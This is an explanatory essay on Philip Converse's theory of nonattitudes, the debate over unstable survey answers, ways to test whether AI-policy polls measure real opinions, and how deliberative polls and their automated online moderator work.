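# Converse's Nonattitudes and Deliberative Polling on AI

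## Why Converse concluded that many survey answers are not opinions

Polls on artificial intelligence (AI) report, for example, what percentage of adults favour a licence for companies that build powerful AI systems. People readily answer survey questions about matters they have never considered, so anyone who relies on such a figure needs to know whether the answers reflect opinions. A nonattitude is an answer to a survey question from someone who has no opinion on the matter. The American political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that large parts of an electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. Political scientists have disputed the claim ever since. The same problem motivates James Fishkin's deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after balanced briefing,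 moderated small-group discussion and questions to experts.

### Constraint and the panel survey

Converse began with constraint, the degree to which a person's position on one issue predicts their position on another. In 1958 researchers asked candidates for the US Congress and a national sample similar questions about jobs, schools, housing, race and foreign policy. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation between positions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 in the national sample. The correlation between party preference and issue positions was 0.39 among the candidates and 0.11 among the public.

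Low constraint does not prove that people lack opinions. Each citizen might combine beliefs in a way that makes sense to them personally, and many such combinations would look like disorder in the averages. Converse thought that repeated interviews could settle the question. If the combinations were real, the same person should give much the same answers each time.

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center ran a panel survey, which asked the same national sample the same questions each time. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 that coin tosses would have produced. Converse had no such panel of politicians, but he guessed from how well their survey answers matched their recorded votes that about 18 members of Congress in 20 would take the same side two years apart.

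The panel members' party loyalty was far more stable than their position on any issue, which is odd if people support a party only to get the policies they want. Their answers tended to be less stable on issues further from daily life. Answers on school desegregation and job guarantees were fairly stable, and answers on foreign aid were less so. The least stable answers were about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

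Converse thought these people had not simply changed their minds, and *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review prepared for a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, sets out his reasons. The national totals barely moved, so changes of opinion in one direction would have had to cancel changes in the other almost exactly. The correlations over time didn't fit either. If opinions drift, and answers two years apart correlate at 0.4, then answers four years apart should correlate at roughly 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. In the survey panel, however, answers from 1956 predicted those of 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did.

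### The black-and-white model

Converse explained this pattern with a black-and-white model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. The time between interviews makes no difference in this model, because fixed opinions last and a random answer is as hard to predict after two years as after four. The only other explanation he could find was that people deliberately switched sides at every interview, which he did not find believable.

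A simplified case with two evenly split sides makes the arithmetic clear. Let s be the share of people with fixed opinions. All of them repeat themselves from one interview to the next, and half of the random answerers do so by luck, so the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2.

If 65 percent of people take the same side twice, as on Converse's typical issue, then s, the share who hold an opinion, is 30 percent. The other 35 percent answered at random and happened to repeat themselves. So only 46 percent (0.30/0.65) of the people who look consistent hold an opinion. A third interview rules out half of the random answerers who matched twice. That leaves 47.5 people in 100 with three matching answers, and 63 percent of those hold an opinion.

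A single poll can't separate people who hold an opinion from people who answer at random. Suppose that 30 people in 100 hold an opinion on a licence for AI companies, 24 of them in favour, and the other 70 answer at random and split evenly. The poll will show 59 percent in favour (24 + 35), although support among people with an opinion is 80 percent. If the random answerers also tend to say yes to whatever the interviewer reads out, the figure will be higher still, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

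The model is strict enough to test. Anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must be a random answerer, so among the switchers the 1958 answers should be useless for predicting the 1960 answers. The people who did not switch are a mixture of opinion holders and lucky guessers, and for them the correlation should be positive but well short of 1. Converse tried this first on the question about power and housing. He chose it because little had happened in those years to change a settled mind on the subject, and because the subject lay so far from most people's experience. The model required correlations of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the rest. The panel gave 0.004 and 0.49. (The 0.47 does not come out of the simplified formula, because the test also used the difference between strong and weak agreement, as Converse (1974), in *Comment*, later explained.)

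The fit was poorer on the other issues, with pairs such as 0.07 and 0.35, and Converse doubted that any of them would pass a formal test. He attributed this to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds. In his 1974 reply to critics he went further and said that nobody should apply the model to those items, because it assumes that true attitudes do not change. The famous fit was therefore found on only one question, chosen as the most likely to show it. Converse acknowledged at the time that extending the lesson to other issues was a judgement about what is reasonable.

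Converse described the electorate as divided into issue publics, each made up of the people who hold real opinions on a given issue. To estimate roughly who belonged to each, he excluded everyone whose answers had switched and everyone who had at any point said they had no opinion. None of his eight issue publics included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest, for power and housing, included less than 20 percent. Membership overlapped only loosely, so someone who cared deeply about race policy might have no view on foreign aid. Among people who belonged to two issue publics, constraint between the two issues rose towards the level found among congressional candidates, so nonattitudes account for much of the disorder he had first observed.

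Converse introduced the name in a companion essay, "Attitudes and Non-Attitudes" (1970), which treated random answering as a measurement problem in its own right. According to Smith, he explained in this and later papers that people without an opinion answer anyway because they want to hide their ignorance or oblige the interviewer. He came to regard people who say "don't know" as the members of the same group who admit they have no opinion.

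### Stable opinions and noisy questions

In the 1970s several critics blamed the questions rather than the respondents. They attributed the inconsistency to measurement error, which is variation in answers that comes from the question or the moment while the opinion stays the same. John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued in 1974 that people have steady underlying attitudes, but that passing influences and blunt questions make their answers vary around those attitudes. Achen (1975) built a statistical model of the vagueness in survey questions and answer categories, applied it to the Michigan panel, and concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions. Erikson (1979) reanalyzed the same panel in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes* and rejected the black-and-white model in its literal form.

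Their objection is serious because noise of this kind can produce exactly the same pattern of responses as random answering. In a second version of the simplified case, everybody has an opinion, but loose wording or the mood of the day leads each person to report their own side in only 77 percent of interviews and the opposite side in the other 23 percent. The two publics compare as follows.

| | 30% have fixed opinions, 70% answer at random | Everyone has an opinion and reports it 77% of the time |
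|---|---|---|
| Same side in two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Same side in three interviews | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Switchers who repeat their latest answer at the next interview | 50% | 50% |
| Non-switchers who repeat their answer at the next interview | 73% | 73% |
| People who hold an opinion | 30% | 100% |

Even the test on the switchers gives the same result under both explanations. A longer gap between interviews doesn't help tell them apart either, because a steady opinion with fresh noise each time gives the same correlation after four years as after two. Erikson found that the two-year correlations in the panel were almost as low as the four-year ones, as either side would expect.

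Converse anticipated part of this argument. In a footnote he granted that even the power and housing answers could be described as those of people torn between two sides, but he called that description absurd because it would mean that one question drew firm answers from some people and left all the rest in perfect balance. But the public in the right-hand column needs only a moderate lean that does not always show, not perfect balance, so his objection does not apply to it, at least in the simplified case.

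His comparison between people is harder to rebut. Converse used the open-ended parts of the interviews to identify respondents who had shown an interest of their own in a particular controversy, then looked at their answers to the structured question on it. Those answers were much more stable over time, nearly as stable as party loyalty. Since the same wording worked well enough for people who already cared about the subject, he argued that reliability cannot be a property of the question alone. A defender of measurement error can still reply that people who care tend to hold stronger positions, so random error seldom moves their answers from one side to the other. But anyone who makes this reply concedes that people without strong positions are different.

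Converse also replied that politicians were fighting over these questions, so people's trouble in answering them was informative in itself. He thought a team that had written reliable questions on other subjects was unlikely to have written poor ones on policy. He also maintained that elites could handle the same simple questions. Smith thought this last argument was weak for the United States, because Converse had inferred the elites' stability from their constraint, without a panel, and because elites were often asked different questions. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney 2019) reports that later studies asked both groups identical questions and found elites much more stable than the public.

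Some of the noise still comes from the questionnaire, and a better questionnaire would remove that part. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five national surveys that each interviewed people three times. They found that reliability varied with the design of the question. For instance, questions with more answer options tended to be more reliable.

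### Answers from whatever comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) complained that nobody had explained what "measurement error" consisted of, though it made up half or more of the variation in typical answers. They also thought Converse and his critics were both wrong to assume that a person normally has a single attitude on an issue. In their account, most people have a mixture of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other. When asked a question, people average whichever considerations happen to be in mind. Recent thoughts and those the questionnaire has just raised come to mind more easily.

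One of their respondents, a teacher, wanted more government services and spending in May 1987 because the schools were in crisis and needed money. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention the schools. The teacher had thought of different things on the two occasions, and had neither answered at random nor misread the question.

The teacher belonged to a study designed to catch such shifts. Interviewers questioned 457 people in May and 360 in June, and asked them to say in their own words what had gone through their minds as they answered. When all of a person's remarks across both interviews favored the same side, the person gave the same answer both times in 87 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the issue. When the remarks were evenly divided, the figure was 50 to 59 percent, though only 7 to 11 people per issue fell into that group.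 The pattern was weaker in the half of the sample that had to think aloud before answering, which Zaller and Feldman attributed mainly to errors in classifying the remarks. They also found that conflicting remarks within a single interview hardly predicted whether a person's answer would change, so people like the teacher seem not to notice that they have thoughts on both sides.

This gives the 77 percent in the table a third meaning. If one consideration decides each answer, a person with 77 of 100 considerations on one side will choose that side 77 percent of the time, even if the question is sound. The theory also explains why an earlier question can shift answers in one direction, which purely random answering cannot. In a Cold War experiment, 37 percent of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters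 should be allowed into Russia, the figure was 73 percent. The earlier question had made people think about fairness, and it is hard to say which figure was public opinion.

### What survives of the thesis

Converse's idea that people with unstable answers choose at random, as if tossing a coin, has held up worst. *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (Hill and Kriesi 2001) added a group of people who change their minds for good reasons to his model, then fitted it to four rounds of interviews with Swiss citizens about measures against pollution. People with unstable answers looked more like Zaller's ambivalent people than like people choosing at random. The results also counted against the view that flawed questions cause most of the instability.

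That view gained strong new support in 2008, when Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged many survey items on the same broad area of policy and found that the averages were stable. Averaging tends to cancel the random variation in individual answers, so the result lies closer to any stable underlying attitude. But as Freeder and colleagues point out, averaging removes random variation from any source, including variation in the opinions themselves. A stable average is also weak evidence that someone has an opinion on any one proposal. A person may reliably lean towards more government intervention in the economy and have no view on a particular bill.

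Freeder and colleagues tested whether the questions or the opinions were at fault for unstable answers. They reasoned that averaging answers to several questions should produce stable results for everyone if the questions were at fault, but should fail for people who know little about the issue if the opinions were. Earlier researchers had tried this with tests of general political knowledge and got mixed results. Freeder and colleagues used a more specific measure, which was whether a person could say which presidential candidate or party stood to the left of the other on the issue. In a US panel interviewed in 1972 and 1976, they averaged answers to four economic questions. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. General political knowledge made far less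 difference, with correlations ranging from 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth to 0.67 in the most knowledgeable.

They estimate that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. This is closer to Converse's issue publics than to Achen's stable electorate, though a stable view need not be a thoughtful one. People's views were stable mainly when they knew their party's position and agreed with it, and the measure cannot show whether they had chosen the party for its policy or adopted the policy from the party. On a new issue, where the parties have not yet taken clear and opposite positions, people cannot get a steady answer from their party.

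The most recent panel analysis, Nepaul and Stern's *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It found that party identification was fairly stable in the US General Social Survey, but that between 66 and 82 percent of the variation in attitudes on immigration and on military, welfare and environmental spending came from volatile sources. The method cannot separate the effect of noisy questions from that of shifting considerations, but in either case Nepaul and Stern doubt that many people hold true attitudes on these issues.

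Converse was probably wrong about what people are thinking when their answers change from one survey to the next, but right that on many issues a large part of the public has no settled position. How large a part depends on the issue, and his ranking of issues is still a fair guide to where settled positions are least common. People are probably more likely to have them on AI in schools or at work, which is close to many people's daily lives, than on licensing the developers of large models, which is more like his question about electric power and housing.

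## How to test whether an AI poll has measured opinions

A pollster can gauge how many of a poll's answers are nonattitudes by offering "don't know" as an answer, asking what respondents know, asking about something that does not exist, varying the wording, and interviewing the same people again. Each of these five checks detects only some nonattitudes.

### Offering "don't know"

Many people who have no opinion won't say so unless the question offers a "don't know" option. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found in the 1970s that offering this option typically raised the share of people who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points, according to Smith. When the General Social Survey asked Americans in 1978 to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7 percent answered "don't know" if the question didn't mention that option, and 22.4 percent did if it was mentioned.

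The best-known recent figure on AI comes from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. In that poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27 percent answered "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That leaves about 1 percent with no opinion, which is hard to believe for any question about technology policy.

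*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll from earlier that month in which only half of 1,502 registered voters answered "too fast". The 14-point gap may reflect unsettled opinion, but differences between the polls could also explain it. AP-NORC surveyed all adults, while the other poll surveyed only registered voters and was commissioned for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. A difference in answer options could also produce the whole gap. If AP-NORC had offered "don't know", and 22 percent of the people giving each of the other three answers had chosen it instead, its 64 percent would have fallen to 50. Anyone comparing the two figures therefore needs to see both questionnaires first.

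Comparisons within one poll are safer, because the respondents and the format stay the same. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in September 2026. Two percent were not sure whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, while 29 percent were not sure whether they approved of his handling of AI policy.

The check misclassifies people in both directions. Smith estimates that between a third and a half of the people who decline to take a side have thoughts on the issue but are torn between the two sides. Others are shy or want the interview to end. Many people without an opinion also answer anyway. Interviewers in Converse's panel told respondents that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion and asked them to say so if they had none, yet the answers on power and housing still looked largely random.

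### Asking about facts, and about laws that do not exist

Knowledge questions can identify some of the people who ignore the invitation. Smith cites a Gallup poll from the 1970s in which 96 percent of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget. A quarter of them did not know whether the budget was balanced, 8 percent wrongly thought it was, and only 3 percent knew the rough size of the deficit. Of those who called a balanced budget very important, 65 percent knew that it was unbalanced, compared with 85 percent of those who called it unimportant.

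However, ignorance of a fact doesn't prove that someone has no opinion. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes minimum wages on principle and can reject an increase without knowing the current rate. The most useful questions are therefore about what a proposal would do. For an AI licence, a pollster might ask which companies would need one. Freeder and colleagues' results support this choice, since stable answers were associated with knowledge of the particular issue.

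AI polls more often ask people how much they have heard about AI, which is a weak substitute for a factual quiz. Respondents may also have different things in mind when they answer. The newsletter writer secondraven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, repeated a 2025 poll with 500 US adults, used AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of, and found that they were judging different things as "AI". A factual quiz would not reveal this, but an open question after the main one, such as "What did you have in mind?", can.

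A question about an invented law is a harsher test. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and 33 percent took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and between 26 and 31 percent offered opinions. Many of these people had reasons for their answers. Supporters of one of the bills, the Monetary Control Act, often inferred from its name that it would curb inflation, and they wanted inflation curbed. The act dealt with bank regulation, so their answers reflected an opinion about inflation rather than about the act.

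A pollster could ask about an invented "Algorithm Standards Act" alongside a real AI bill. This would need only one extra question and a note afterwards telling respondents that the act was invented. AI pollsters seem not to have tried it. The result would show how readily this sample answers without knowledge, but the pollster couldn't simply subtract it from support for the real bill, because some respondents will have heard of the real one.

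### Changing the words

Pollsters can also give random halves of a sample different versions of a question, or follow the answer with a counterargument and ask again. People with firm opinions should be less affected by either. Across 287 counterarguments in US polls between 1973 and 2018, an average of 38 percent of respondents switched to the opposite side or to "don't know". The share ranged from 2 to 86 percent, so the average is only a rough benchmark. A switch can also be a sensible response to a good argument, and someone with no opinion may repeat the first answer to seem consistent.

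Experiments of this kind on AI policy appear to be scarce. In one, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta showed 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025). The positive account lowered support for regulation. Some pollsters instead build the objection into the question. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead over China. Support survived that objection, but the poll can't show how much the objection mattered without a second version of the question that omits it.

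Polling on California's Senate Bill 1047 came close to a natural experiment. The bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. Interest groups on both sides commissioned polls, and The American Prospect identified the groups behind them. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce was behind the poll described in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, ran several polls, including *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI agreed on the wording of its last poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a critic of AI regulation.

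| 2024 | Sponsor | What the question told respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and add safeguards; no objections | 77% | not given |
| July | AIPI | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August | California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency, fines for small startups, companies leaving; no argument in favor | 28% | 46% |
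| September | AIPI, with Dean Ball | Safety protocols, audits and a state board, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's question was misleading as well as one-sided. The Chamber warned respondents that "small startup companies" could face fines of tens of millions of dollars, although, as The American Prospect pointed out, the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model. In the previous question, it had told them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The May question described the bill more fairly but left out every objection to it.

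The 49-point spread could arise without people answering at random, because respondents were in effect judging different bills. Somebody could sensibly support tests for catastrophic risks and oppose heavy fines on startups. But a person who already had a view of SB 1047 would have given much the same answer to both questions, so few respondents can have had one. The polls with arguments on both sides agree much better. AIPI's two August polls, at 65 and 70 percent, were close to the 62 percent that it found with Ball's help. Those figures are fair and useful estimates of how Californians react to a short, balanced description they have just read, but not of opinions they already held.

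AIPI's July poll also shows the effect of leaving out a "not sure" option. When respondents had that option, 38 percent were not sure whether their legislators should vote for the bill. Three questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure". Nearly everyone answered, and 60 percent said "just right".

### Asking the same people again

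Converse relied on the fifth check, the only one that shows directly whether individuals keep their positions. It is harder to use on AI, which is constantly in the news, than on a quiet issue like power and housing. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the autumn of 2026, leaders of the companies building the most powerful models were calling for a slowdown, while Trump was resisting one because of competition with China. So a person who said "about right" in August and "too fast" in October may have had good reason to change.

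A short interval reduces this problem, but after only a few days people may remember their first answer and repeat it. Zaller and Feldman's interviews were about a month apart, which seems a reasonable gap for AI polls too. The pollster should also record what happened between the interviews and ask respondents whether they heard about it.

The direction of the changes also helps distinguish unstable answers from persuasion. Suppose that 64 percent say "too fast" in both interviews, but 15 percent of the sample have left that answer and another 15 percent have joined it. Changes that cancel out like this are more likely to be instability than persuasion. If "too fast" instead rises from 54 to 64 percent and hardly anyone moves the other way, particularly among people who missed the news, a real change of mind is more likely. Even then, researchers cannot distinguish a nonattitude from measurement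 error with re-interviews alone. Asking several questions about the same proposal and averaging the answers, as Freeder and colleagues did, would help.

Re-interview studies of AI opinion also seem to be rare. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers 1,320 US adults questioned in June and July 2026, most of whom the center appears to have interviewed before. Totals from such a survey are not enough to tell whether people kept their opinions, because a total can stay the same while half the sample changes sides. Anyone with access to the individual answers can check this with a table comparing each person's first answer with their second.

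### Unease about AI and views on a rule

The checks produce different results for different kinds of AI question. If the random answerers in the black-and-white model spread themselves evenly over the options, their share of the sample can be no larger than the least popular option's share multiplied by the number of options. In the AP-NORC poll on AI's pace, which had three options, only 8 percent said "too slow", so at most 24 percent answered at random, and at least 56 of the 64 percent who said "too fast" had some reason for it. In the Chamber's poll on SB 1047, the least popular of five options drew 11 percent, so up to 55 percent could have answered at random. These are upper limits, not estimates, and people without an opinion rarely spread themselves so evenly. Still, the answers on AI's pace are much too lopsided for random answering to explain.

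Those people could have been answering from a general mood, as the supporters of the Monetary Control Act did. That hardly matters for a question about AI's pace, which is meant to measure a general mood, but it is a serious problem for a question about a specific bill, because the pollster will report the mood as a view of the bill.

The "not sure" answers fit this account. In *Trump and AI*, only 11 percent were not sure whether they put safety or innovation first, and 76 percent chose safety. In AIPI's July poll, about 20 percent were not sure about requiring safety measures in general, compared with 34 percent for a new Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance and 35 percent for a public cloud computing platform. People seem to become unsure when a proposal involves unfamiliar institutions, not simply because it is specific. Only 20 percent were not sure about an emergency shutdown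 capability, which is a specific rule but easy to picture.

Californians showed a similar contrast a year later. In the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), 77 percent agreed that the government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and plan how to prevent harm, but only 45 percent supported a state-run public computing cluster. The 77 percent may be somewhat high, because people without an opinion tend to agree with survey statements.

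Not many people can take their view from their party yet, either. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent of AP-NORC's respondents chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Other polls that September gave mixed results. The New York Times and Siena found a small Republican advantage on AI, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents favored the Democrats on the issue.

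So the unease is probably real, though without re-interviews this is an inference. It also may not matter much to voters, since those in Gold's report ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. A legislator could reasonably take these polls as evidence that the public wants caution, but they are poor evidence of support for any particular agency, threshold or penalty.

### Informed surveys

If people have no view of a proposal, a pollster can help them form one before asking for it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation does this with an informed survey, in which respondents read a briefing, rate arguments for and against a proposal, and then give their verdict. Experts from each side review the material. This is far cheaper than a deliberative poll, because each respondent works alone online for about 20 minutes.

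*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in online panels about a rule requiring AI programs to pass tests before they are used for decisions about things like loans, jobs or medical coverage. Respondents read five arguments on each side. Between 77 and 84 percent found each supporting argument convincing, as did between 59 and 69 percent for each opposing argument. Afterward, 79 percent favored the rule and 20 percent opposed it. Support expressed after reading five objections, each of which most respondents found convincing, is better evidence of an opinion than a bare yes or no.

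The 79 percent is still hard to interpret. The program asked for a verdict only after the briefing, so the survey cannot show whether the briefing created the support, reduced it or made no difference. The briefing also compared the tests to those for new drugs, a comparison rejected in one of the opposing arguments. Almost nobody refused to answer or said "don't know", although 9 percent had said at the start that they had heard nothing at all about recent developments in AI. On a separate scale from 0 to 10, 15 percent rated the rule 5, "just tolerable", but the final question offered them only "favor" and "oppose".

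Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. The Program for Public Consultation reports that support for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2025. If the two surveys reached different people, the fall could reflect a few people withdrawing their support, or many people changing their minds in both directions.

A sponsor could fix part of this cheaply by asking a random half of the sample for an opinion before the briefing and re-interviewing everyone a few weeks later. But respondents would still be reading the arguments alone. They could not question an expert or hear from someone whose loan application a computer had rejected, and nobody would notice if they skimmed.

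## How to run a deliberative poll and what deliberation does to opinions

A deliberative poll includes discussion, which an informed survey lacks. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who invented it, bases part of his case for it on Converse's work. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) cite Converse's 1964 essay on nonattitudes, but add that many nonattitudes may be "minimal attitudes", or opinions based on very little. A more precise ordinary poll would only measure these opinions more exactly. Fishkin and Luskin therefore propose to estimate what people would think if they knew more about an issue and had discussed it under good conditions.

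Nonattitudes are only one of the problems Fishkin wants to solve. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin and colleagues also discuss rational ignorance, the economist Anthony Downs's term for people having little incentive to study policy because one person's view hardly ever affects it. Many people also hear mainly one side of an argument, or false claims, and those most eager to speak up are unrepresentative. Someone with a firm opinion may still be badly informed for these reasons. A deliberative poll gives everyone the same treatment, so a change in the results does not show who started with no opinion. A sponsor who wants to know that must include the checks for nonattitudes in the first survey.

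### The procedure

Organizers start with a random sample and interview it before they invite anyone to the event. They can then compare the opinions of people who come with those of people who decline, but only on what the interview asked about. The main danger is that only people who care about the topic accept. In a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part, according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. Each participant received $200, which helps to attract uninterested people. Fishkin and Luskin report that participants in their polls have generally been slightly older, better educated and more interested than those who stayed away.

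The first survey should include every question that the organizers will repeat at the end, some factual questions and a "no opinion" option. It should take place before people are invited to the event, because some will start reading about the topic once they are invited. A Danish poll on joining the euro also surveyed participants when they arrived, and found that in the weeks before the event, supporters and opponents had each mostly learned facts that favored their own side. During the weekend, each side learned facts that it had previously avoided.

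Participants next receive briefing materials with the facts and the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people who disagree about the issue checks the materials. According to Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* (2026), Fishkin tells committee members that they need not agree with the materials, as long as they agree that the materials are balanced and accurate. This check works well against slanted wording but less well against omissions, because a committee is unlikely to notice that an argument is missing if none of its members would make it.

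At the event, organizers randomly assign participants to groups of about ten, so that people meet others unlike themselves. A moderator encourages quiet participants to speak, keeps talkative ones from dominating and makes sure the group discusses every proposal. Stanford's moderators don't share opinions, ask for a show of hands or correct false statements. This keeps them neutral, but an error can go uncorrected if no participant or expert challenges it.

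The groups write questions for a panel of experts and policymakers with competing views. Most of the questions are about costs and consequences, on which experts disagree, so an unbalanced panel could bias participants even if the briefing materials are balanced. Afterward, participants answer the original questions again in private and are not asked to reach a joint verdict.

Organizers also have to track people who leave before this final survey. For Fishkin's 2021 poll on climate and energy, the published analysis covers 962 participants, but Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, count 1,262 people assigned to at least one discussion. If mainly people who dislike where the discussion is going leave, the final survey will exaggerate the change in opinion.

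### Calculating the effect

A control group answers both surveys without taking part in anything between them. The estimated effect of deliberation is the participants' change in opinion minus the control group's. In this invented example, the question is whether companies should need a licence to build powerful AI systems.

| Support for a licence (invented figures) | First survey | Second survey | Change |
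|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48% | 60% | +12 points |
| Control group | 50% | 53% | +3 points |
| Estimated effect of deliberation | | | +9 points |

Comparing only the final figures would give 7 points, because the participants started 2 points behind.

The margin of error depends on how many people moved in each direction. Suppose that each group has 300 members, that 21 percent of participants moved into support and 9 percent moved out, and that the figures for the control group were 14 and 11 percent. The standard error is then

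√[(0.30 − 0.12²)/300 + (0.25 − 0.03²)/300] ≈ 0.042,

which gives a 95 percent margin of about 8 points either way. An effect of 9 points is therefore only just distinguishable from zero. The true margin is wider still, because people who have talked to one another tend to move together.

Answering a survey twice can change the results even without deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two online deliberative polls held with Meta, one on virtual reality in 2022 and one on AI chatbots in 2023. Within the control groups, which did not deliberate, the variance of the answers, a measure of disagreement, fell by about 6 or 7 percent on a typical question. Without those groups, the organizers might have credited deliberation with bringing people together.

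The subtraction also assumes that, without the event, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Random assignment is the best way to ensure this. If organizers recruit the control group separately, they may be comparing people willing to give up a weekend with people who only agreed to fill in a form.

### The automated moderator

Travel, venues and trained moderators make a deliberative poll expensive. Stanford's online platform replaces the moderator with software that runs video discussions, ideally for 8 to 15 people. Participants join a visible queue and speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. Anyone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which may suggest an argument the group has neglected. Participants vote on when to move to the next proposal, and at the end they draft, edit and rank questions for the experts.

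Most of this is timekeeping. The AI transcribes the discussion, tracks which arguments have come up and flags abusive remarks to a human supervisor. It does not summarize the discussion or check facts. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. On the platform, though, some people have no quiet room or struggle with the technology, and participants don't get to know each other over lunch.

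The climate and energy poll was a larger test. Fishkin and colleagues had 962 Americans deliberate in 104 groups, while a separate random sample of 661 served as the control group. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, nearly always toward doing more about climate change. The 27 questions that divided the parties most are a fairer test. On 22 of them, the change among participants differed significantly from the change in the control group. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear plants.

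The comparison with the control group makes it likely that the event caused these shifts, but it doesn't show whether participants were responding to good arguments or to bias in the materials, since neither would have affected the control group. So a sponsor has to judge the balance of the briefing materials and expert panels directly.

Cheap moderation is also relevant to an objection by the political philosopher Cristina Lafont. If deliberation changes participants' minds, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result, and Lafont asks why they should accept views they had no part in forming. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a good sample shows what the whole public would think under the same conditions, and that the people left out belong to that public. This is a sound defense of the poll as a measurement, but it gives people who disagree no reason to go along with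 the result.

They also hope that news coverage can carry the participants' reasons to everyone else, though they concede that on polarized issues it may do little or even backfire. Word of mouth was not enough in Tanzania, where Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017), in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, found no effect on people in the same communities who had not deliberated. Their most ambitious reply is to let the wider public deliberate too, using the automated moderator. That would answer Lafont if enough people took part. So far, however, the climate poll has shown only that the software works for people recruited by a survey organization, not that millions of others would take part.

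### What discussion adds to information

Two experiments suggest that a sponsor can't skip the event and rely on briefing materials, because the materials alone change opinions less than the whole event does.

The first took place within the New Haven poll. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, chose two local issues, airport expansion and sharing property tax revenue between towns. All participants received briefing materials on both. Half then discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. Everyone answered a survey before switching topics, so each half served as a control group for the other. People who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it a great deal, while those who had only received the briefing materials on it had not.

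Discussion had a smaller effect on views about the airport. In the previous year the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so people had probably already settled their views on the airport. We would expect this from Converse's account, but a study of 133 participants and two issues is modest evidence for it.

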